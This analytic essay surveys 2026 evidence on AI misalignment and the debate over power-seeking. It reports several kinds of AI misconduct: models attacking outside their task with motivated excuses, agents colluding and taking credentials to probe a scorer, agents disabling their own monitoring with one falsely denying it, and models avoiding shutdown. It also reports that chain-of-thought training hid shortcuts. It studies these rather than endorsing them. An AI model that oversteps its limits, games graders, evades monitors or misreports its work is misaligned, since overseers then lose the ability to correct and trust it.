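Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this excuse by replaying the incident. An agent on a long task regularly writes a summary of its work and then continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet connection made up the results of the model's actions. Separately, they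 asked the model whether an attack would hurt anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it went back to the task, it still attacked in every replay the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The excuse therefore doesn't explain much, since the model kept attacking even when it could correctly describe the harm.

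Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked where they had answered that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing the task, but they couldn't confirm this without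 more information about how Anthropic trained the model.

They also suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, which would be misgeneralisation. But if the training rewarded finishing the task and didn't penalise overreach, the training signal was also wrong. These two sources of misalignment can be hard to tell apart from outside the company.

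### Newer models attacked less

The same researchers built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each gave a model a cybersecurity challenge, a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge and, when it didn't, the reasons it stated in its written reasoning.

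| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
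| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters because GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable version might attack.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The later models may have better goals, or they may just be better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

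A model can also look worse than it is when it suspects that its situation isn't real. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might behave better if it thought real people were involved, although its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

The scenarios all involved hacking, with safeguards off, so these percentages don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how rare serious cases are. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for signs that a model had reached the internet, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, all of which it already knew about, and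 nothing else as serious. In those four, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which makes the break-ins more excusable than what Mythos 5 did in July. Other companies have had incidents too. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### A training accident at Google

Much of this evidence comes from models' written reasoning, which training can easily make unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

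A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training rewards both equally. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts that models discussed openly would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that penalising an AI for lying might only teach it to avoid the lies that get caught, and this is a measured example of something very similar. Google cites the accident as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

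Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident there. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) These were mistakes in carrying out a known precaution, so better checks inside the companies could prevent them without new alignment research.

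Mythos 5's motivated reasoning causes a similar problem even if training works as intended. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent may find a plausible excuse instead. After an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason.

### What good results can show

Some tests have gone well. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and that both refused to help with it much less often than earlier models did. But in the same tests, Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of the earlier Opus 4.6.

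These results are evidence against the idea that every capable model constantly looks for chances to undermine its developers. A model that did would probably have taken some of the chances in these tests, unless it recognised them as tests.

Tests are much weaker evidence that a model is safe. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule. A company that used it for a million similar tasks could still see up to 3,000 failures. Even this estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and that the tests resemble the situations it will meet.

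UK AISI notes that this makes alignment harder to test than capability. A capability test has to show what a model can do, whereas an alignment test has to show what it will do when it has the opportunity. One successful hack proves that a model can hack, but it could pass any number of tests without hacking and still do so later. MIRI worries about a system that would behave well in every test until it could win.

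### How dangerous is the misalignment?

In late 2026 some capable systems are clearly misaligned in the ordinary sense that they act against what their developers and users intend. That doesn't mean they could gain great power. In one of the simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 gave up partly because it couldn't get past a captcha, a puzzle websites use to block bots. A system with that problem is far from able to disempower humanity, but the models are improving quickly and such obstacles may not last.

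A powerful system with bad goals might not destroy anything. Svarc compares AI systems to countries, which have long-term goals, put their own citizens first and get into serious conflicts. It doesn't follow that a very powerful country would wipe out humanity, and anyone who claims it would should explain how. Svarc accepts that most goals give a system some reason to seek power. A parent, for example, needs some money and influence to look after children, but more power isn't always worth what the parent would have to give up for it. This reason to seek power would lead to the destruction of humanity only if seeking power were the system's best option for a wide range of goals, even when doing so destroyed humanity.

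This is a good reply to anyone who thinks any flaw in an AI's goals would be fatal. It is weaker against MIRI, which tries to explain how a superintelligence would kill people, mainly by taking the resources they need. Misalignment can also do harm in the meantime. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger to finish an exercise, even though it showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake.

### Catastrophe with obedient AI

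Even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, terrorists could use one to design a pathogen. A small group could also use obedient AI to seize power. Overthrowing a government normally takes the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse or warn others. If AI systems ran the weapons, the surveillance and the administration, whoever controlled those systems could do it with far fewer people. The same systems could then help the new rulers stay in power, because obedient AI wouldn't defect. Such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent and worldwide, which rival countries with their own AI might prevent.

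Whether a well-aligned AI would refuse to help with a coup depends on whose intentions it is aligned with. In the ordinary sense of the word, an AI that carries out a coup for its owner is aligned, because it does what its owner intends. If "aligned" instead means that an AI never helps with anything terrible, the claim that misalignment is necessary for a catastrophe is true by definition, and therefore empty.

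Developers can and should train models to refuse such orders, but a few company insiders may be able to get around this. UK AISI tested models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so developers can clearly supply such versions. An insider might also plant a secret loyalty during training. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove a "backdoor" that made a model misbehave only when its instructions contained a particular trigger.

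Misalignment is therefore necessary for a takeover by AI but not for a catastrophe involving AI. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk of a takeover but could increase the risk that people use AI to cause a catastrophe. Companies can limit this second risk by requiring several people to approve any change to a model's safeguards, and by keeping records of the model's use that no single executive can delete. Governments can do the same for the AI in their armies and police forces.

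### Changing what models learn

Most alignment training happens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pretraining text also affects the model's alignment. A lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model that learns from it might come to expect AI assistants to behave this way, and then do so itself.

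The researchers trained four models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The first model used ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most of the documents about AI, which made up roughly 9% of the text. The third and fourth used the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations in the third model's artificial documents and well in the fourth's.

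The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect would spread to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any later training.

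| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Much of the effect remained after all four models went through the same conversation and safety training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

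After the later training, however, the model with extra documents about misaligned AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Writing about dangerous AI may therefore do less harm than the first set of results implies.

Adding the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and the models lost at most 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of ability. Developers could try the method on their next models without redesigning anything, although a company with a rival close behind may resent even a small loss of ability.

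The experiment's main weakness is that it measured answers to multiple-choice questions. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harming people and then attack them anyway. The next step is to try the method on a large model and see what the model does over hours of difficult work. The Mythos 5 findings also suggest a more direct change, which is to train agents on long tasks that can't be finished within the rules and reward them for stopping and telling the user.

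### Better tests and decisions about release

Developers already combine several safety techniques in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai show how much the benefit depends on whether the techniques fail in the same cases. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. Dung and Mai reviewed seven techniques and tentatively found that many weaknesses are shared. The same reasoning applies to testing, since a model that can recognise tests could pass all of them. Research on more realistic tests may help more than adding another test of the same kind.

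Outside testers also need better access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed Anthropic's assessment for the independent evaluator METR. They worked only from the company's internal report, so they couldn't check much of the underlying evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it didn't remove anything and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The later investigation of Mythos 5 went further, because UK AISI's researchers could read the model's full reasoning. UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR.

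If a model does badly in testing, the company can withhold it from the public, but some of the danger remains if the company still uses it internally. The company may give the model access to the code and computers used to build the next one, and outsiders have less chance to notice problems. Companies could reduce this risk by letting UK AISI or METR test their strongest models before wider use, including internal use.

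### What would settle whether alignment keeps pace

Results from UK AISI's scenarios are mixed so far. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 0% for Opus 5.5.

The most useful experiment would find out why it fell. Researchers could look only at runs in which the newer models show no sign of suspecting a test, though a model might suspect one without writing it down. They could also try to interfere with the suspicion directly, using a technique Dung and Mai describe called representation engineering, which finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and then alters them. If researchers could suppress a model's recognition of tests and the model still didn't attack, its good behaviour would be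 much more convincing.

It would also help to know whether improvements carry over to situations that nobody trained for. Tice and colleagues checked this by holding back some of their questions, and independent testers could do the same by keeping whole types of task secret from developers. Records of real use would be another check if people outside the company could examine them.

If alignment is keeping pace with capability, each more capable generation of models should misbehave less, both in these secret tasks and in real use, and should act consistently with its answers about what is harmful. If the improvement disappears whenever a model detects no monitoring, developers have mostly trained it to recognise tests.

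## Does danger require open-ended goals, and can useful AI do without them?

A system with flawed goals should do less damage if it stops when its task is done. A developer who can't be sure that a model is aligned could therefore give it only small jobs with clear endings, although the model might still put a lot of effort into a small job.

### Ten paperclips

Suppose an AI agent's goal is to make ten paperclips, and it always does whatever makes success most likely. It makes ten and counts them, but its camera may be faulty, so it is only 90% sure that there are ten. If each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, its confidence rises to 99%, then 99.9%, and so on. It never reaches 100%, so another recount always helps slightly. So does making spare paperclips, buying a better camera, or stopping anyone from switching it off before it has checked again. The philosopher Nick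 Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) about an AI that has to make a million paperclips.

One solution is to penalize effort. If the penalty for each recount equals the loss of 0.1 percentage points of confidence, the agent stops after two recounts, because a third would add only 0.09 points. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent causes. If it covers only the agent's own recounts, the agent can start another program and leave it counting.

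The developer could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. The agent could then stop early, but it wouldn't have to, since taking over the paperclip factory would also meet that standard.

All of this assumes an agent that maximises something. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that this assumption may not describe real AI systems well.

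### Instrumental convergence

Extra resources and continued operation would help with almost any goal, not just paperclips. This is the basis of instrumental convergence, but Thorstad argues that people use the term for claims of very different strength:

- Some things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore try to get them.
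- These agents would try to get so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for an AI takeover depends on the last claim, and Thorstad thinks people usually defend only the weaker ones. Most people who want more money don't want to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

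### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues, including Critch, tried to formalize instrumental convergence. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. An optimal agent chooses the moves with the highest total.

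Suppose one move leads to a single outcome, A, and another leads to a choice of B, C or D. Each outcome gets a value at random from the same range, with no ties. All four are equally likely to be the best, so the second move leads to the best one three times in four. If A is being switched off and the others are ways of carrying on, three quarters of randomly chosen agents would rather carry on. With 99 ways of carrying on, 99% would.

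Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*. Subtracting R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, leaves only the rewards from later states. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the agent stays in whichever outcome it picks, power is the average value of the best outcome it can reach. When the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is 0.5 after the first move and 0.75 after the second.

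The theorems don't require evenly spread values. Suppose A is worth 10 and the others are worth 1, 2 and 3, so the agent prefers to switch off. If the 10 is swapped with any of the other three values, the agent prefers to carry on. Turner and colleagues proved a similar but much more general result. If the possibilities opened up by one move include a copy of those opened up by another, differing only in their labels, and the agent can't reach either set any other way, then at least as many rearrangements of the values favour the move with more possibilities as favour the other.

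A switched-off agent has no further choices, so most rearrangements of its rewards favour staying on. Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar later applied the idea to trained agents. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour during training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue, such an agent will probably continue.

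### Trained systems aren't random draws

Thorstad's main objection to Krakovna and Kramar is that training also affects behaviour in situations it didn't cover. Someone who finds a pet albino snake unattended could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. Listing more such options hardly lowers the chance that they will walk away, even if they have never seen an albino snake. Likewise, a model that has learned what theft is can usually recognise a new kind of theft.

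The figure of three in four in the small case depends on every ordering of the outcomes being equally likely. If training makes an agent prefer shutdown 95% of the time when someone asks for it, the number of alternatives doesn't matter much.

Thorstad also tests the theorems with Dreamland, an imaginary network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is good, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But it may be bad, because an agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, in which case counting states isn't a good way to predict behaviour.

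A defender of the theorems could answer that an agent with goals in the outside world gains nothing from Dreamland, just as it gains nothing from being off. That seems right, but this answer depends on knowing what the agent's goals are about, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to require little information about goals.

The better reply is that training isn't random and may push agents in a dangerous direction. Companies reward agents for finishing tasks, and an agent can't finish a task once it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. This argument doesn't depend on counting outcomes. Thorstad also relies heavily on models' moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible reasons. But Mythos 5 could say that an attack would hurt a real person and then carry it out, so a good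 answer doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

### When models avoid shutdown

Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and answered more problems in 88 to 95% of runs.

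Clearer instructions helped a lot. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. That rate fell to 2% when the instructions put shutdown ahead of everything else. In a follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda eliminated the problem in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

This looks more like confusion about which instruction mattered most than a general desire to survive. It does show that a short, harmless task can give a model a reason to avoid shutdown, which is the weaker form of instrumental convergence. But causing anything like a catastrophe would not have helped the models, and most of the thirteen caused little trouble.

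The problem could be harder to solve. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown whenever it expects a better outcome from staying on. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what the agent expects. For example, his dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI could also treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be dangerous.

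This works if the AI cares what people want and trusts their judgement. An AI that had learned to care only about its task would have much less reason to comply. Thorstad accepts this but thinks anyone who predicts such an AI should explain why training would produce it.

### Some power isn't all power

Even if AI systems seek power, they may not seek enough to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales seeks power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, when it puts itself in a better position to save them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow adds that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

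Thorstad suggests two ways an agent could be misaligned enough to accept a catastrophe. It could care far too little about human disempowerment, or it could value something else so much that the gains outweigh the harm. An open-ended goal can lead to the second. Suppose an agent counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 points. If finishing its task is worth 10 points, it will never accept that loss to finish the task. But if it gets a point for every dollar it earns, with no upper limit, a plan that earns a million dollars is worth the loss.

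With a limited goal, even a little concern for people can be enough to restrain an agent. If the ten paperclips are worth 10 points, raising the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.009 points. An agent that cared even slightly about the people it would inconvenience would stop at 99.9%. But an agent that gave no weight to people would carry on, however small the task, so a limited goal is useful protection only if the agent cares at least a little about people.

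The strongest reply to Thorstad is MIRI's argument that an AI could disempower people just by taking the resources they need. This argument applies best to AIs with open-ended goals, because an AI that needs only a little land has no reason to take all of it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to use a specific flaw to break into a specific program and retrieve a short piece of data as proof. The tasks had clear endings, and the agents had limited budgets.

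Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), whom METR and Redwood Research sent to investigate, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to message each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

Many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw the agent had to use didn't give access to the data. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the targets. The agents soon worked out how to generate the right answers without breaking into anything. But they thought the automated scorer would check their methods too, so they started looking for ways to fool it. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing for more than one reason per agent.

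| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping or empowering other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and some of the categories overlap. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. Still, they concluded that the main motive was probably to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers.

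This resembles the paperclip case. The agents already had answers that would have passed, because OpenAI hadn't switched on the check they were guarding against. They still did an enormous amount of further work to make sure the answers would count. In two thirds of the sample, the agents also seemed to seek infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for many purposes.

A limit on each agent's budget didn't limit the group. Agents that were running out of time passed on their work, so the project lasted longer than many of them did. One agent with a larger budget took over a predecessor's notes and went on to coordinate hundreds of others.

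Several agents ended their runs early or risked failing their own tasks to get information for the other agents, which doesn't fit the picture of an agent maximising its own score. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included cooperation with other agents in some cases, which might explain this behaviour. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", so training for persistence may also have contributed.

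The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues searched roughly 1,300 records and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which tried to.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave the personal view that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Another jump of similar size might lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's research.

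The incident is strong evidence that agents can pursue access and influence nobody gave them, even when their tasks are limited, but much weaker evidence that they would try to disempower humanity. The agents were mostly pursuing a passing score, and they rarely tried to hide from people. Cotra's scenario requires later agents to care about continuing their operation after the original tasks end. That is possible, but the July agents showed little sign of planning for it.

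### Weaker monitoring without a grand plan

Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show that agents can weaken human control without seeking power. In one, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team on October 3. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat system, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts.

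OpenAI discovered the other case on October 6. An agent that was moving a program removed its monitoring to match the version it was copying, then told the user it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the agents as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and reports that OpenAI had seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several other cases.

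Both agents considered keeping the monitoring but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial is harder to excuse than the original changes. Even if both agents were just trying too hard to follow instructions, the security team lost information it needed to catch worse behaviour.

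A clear limit on the goal wouldn't have prevented either case, since both jobs already had one. A rule that agents can't change their own monitoring would have been more useful, if something outside the agent enforced it.

### Narrow services and AI that doesn't act

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes getting the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services. One might design a bridge, another estimate its cost and a third look for faults, with people deciding what to build. Each service would have a limited task and only the resources it needed, so none would have to pursue long-term goals in the world.

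The main drawback is the need for coordination. If a project has 200 hand-offs and each means a five-minute wait for a person, it takes nearly 17 hours longer. Companies will be tempted to automate the hand-offs, and the connected services could then behave much like a single agent. The Hugging Face agents had separate tasks and were meant to be isolated, but they organised themselves into teams.

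Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed a more radical separation in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would have no goals in the world and wouldn't take actions. Scientists could use it for research, and companies could use it to check other AI agents' actions and block any that seemed too dangerous.

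The proposal was a research plan and did not test a full-scale system. The checking role requires very accurate probabilities. If the system allows any action with less than a 0.1% chance of serious harm, an agent that takes 10,000 actions just below the limit would cause about ten serious accidents on average. A company could also turn the Scientist AI into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

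### Training for short steps

In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. This lets the system learn long plans, including plans to cheat. If an apparently pointless action lets the system fool the scorer later and gain 10 points, training makes that action more likely.

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes this credit for later rewards. Each step earns an immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The pointless-looking action earns nothing unless the overseer sees a reason to approve it.

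The researchers tried MONA on a model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that its program could easily pass. With MONA, it earned nothing extra for writing tests that its program would later pass, so it had no reason to make them easy for that purpose.

A system trained this way can still carry out a long project, because the overseer can approve steps whose benefits come later. But the foresight comes from the overseer, so the system may never learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. It can also fool the overseer within a single step. *MONA* accepts this risk because cheating in one step should be easier to fix than cheating across many.

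MONA might have made the Hugging Face attack less likely, since investigating a scorer usually brings reward much later. Nobody can be sure, because the agents' overseer might have approved some of the steps, and a model could also have learned persistence from earlier training.

### What limits cost

Thorstad describes another design, by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, meant to remove a reason for agents to resist shutdown. They trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In simple grid games, the agents learned to choose each available run length about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had.

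An agent that chooses at random between short and long runs can achieve much less than an ordinary agent when more time is useful. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 99. The ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets 99, while the random one gets 50 on average. Cullen and colleagues' main measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. They acknowledge that the total number of coins is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness.

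Thorstad thinks developers should find out why models resist shutdown before they accept such a high alignment tax. If unclear instructions cause most of the resistance, developers can reduce it by writing clearer ones, at a much lower tax. This is good advice for the models in the maths experiment, but it is less reassuring after the Hugging Face attack, where the agents ignored instructions that clearly specified the permitted method.

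Customers mostly want the opposite of these designs. An agent that finishes a long project without supervision saves more work than one that keeps asking for approval, which is partly why Carlsmith expected strong incentives to build such systems. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Dean W. Ball of OpenAI acknowledged that new risks can emerge as AI systems work over longer periods, but the company still wants agents that can do so.

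AI can be useful without open-ended goals in many cases. Translation, medical diagnosis and most programming jobs have natural stopping points. Running a business or a long research programme has no such stopping point, so a company that refuses to fully automate this work will give up some speed. It can recover part of the benefit by dividing the work into stages and giving each stage a budget.

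### Who can set the limits

Open-ended goals aren't necessary for an AI catastrophe. People could make a pathogen using an AI with a narrow task, and competition could disempower people even if every system had a limited job. Even an AI takeover doesn't strictly require a goal that was open-ended from the start, since agents with small tasks can pass work to each other and acquire new aims. But open-ended goals make a takeover more likely, because they give a system more to gain from taking resources and fewer reasons to stop.

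Developers have the most control, since they decide which behavior to reward in training and how long agents can run. They should set limits for groups of agents as well as for individual agents, and keep agents from communicating unless the job requires it. Monitoring should run on systems the agents can't change. Companies that use agents can help by giving them only the access they need, set to expire when the job ends. Regulators could require these limits where a failure would be especially dangerous, such as in power grids.

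A good experiment would measure whether limits still work as models become more capable. Researchers could give several models the same tasks in a sealed environment and vary whether the task is possible, whether the instructions include a clear stopping point, and how much time the agents have. They could also leave extra computing power or credentials within reach and record how much the agents take beyond what they need. If agents stop taking extra resources when the instructions are clear, confusion was probably the main cause. If they take more whenever they have more time, even after finishing the task, that would be much better evidence of dangerous instrumental convergence.

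The researchers should then repeat the experiment with similarly capable models trained with and without MONA. They should also let some of the agents communicate, since the July attack depended on cooperation that wouldn't appear if each agent were tested alone.

No safe experiment can show directly what happens when a superintelligence pursues a goal to the extreme. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that almost any goal pursued this way would cause human extinction, without taking a position on whether it is true. They argue that a useful model of the problem would have to let the AI change or take apart almost anything around it, include an outcome that represents extinction, and do more than label some actions "help" and others "harm". A model with all these features may be too complicated to solve, so evidence about limits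 on goals will probably have to come from weaker systems.

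## Does competition make developers cut safety?

Limiting what an AI agent can do takes development time and often makes the agent less useful, so developers in close competition are tempted to skip the limits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which teams that would all prefer to avoid a disaster can still end up with a high chance of one.

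### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

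Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so a team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The number µ sets how much capability matters to winning compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

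In an example with two teams, µ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, neither team knows how capable either of them is, and both start with total safety. If one team lowers its safety by 1 percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/1.5, or about 0.67 points. It also adds a 1-point chance of disaster if it wins, which happens half the time, so the added risk is 0.5 points. The gain is larger than the added risk, so the team benefits from cutting safety.

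The other team reasons the same way. As both cut safety, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. When both reach *s* = 0.75, a further cut gains 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.5 points, exactly as much as it loses. Neither team can then do better by changing only its own safety level, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 25%.

Competing this way has left both teams worse off. With total safety, each would have had a 50% chance of building a successful AI, and now each has 37.5%.

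For *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s* = µ/(*en*), or total safety if µ is at least *en*.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

Under the formula, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it is less likely to bear the consequences of its own carelessness. More enmity makes beating the others more valuable. In the example, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 25% to 70%, while keeping two teams and lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces it to zero.

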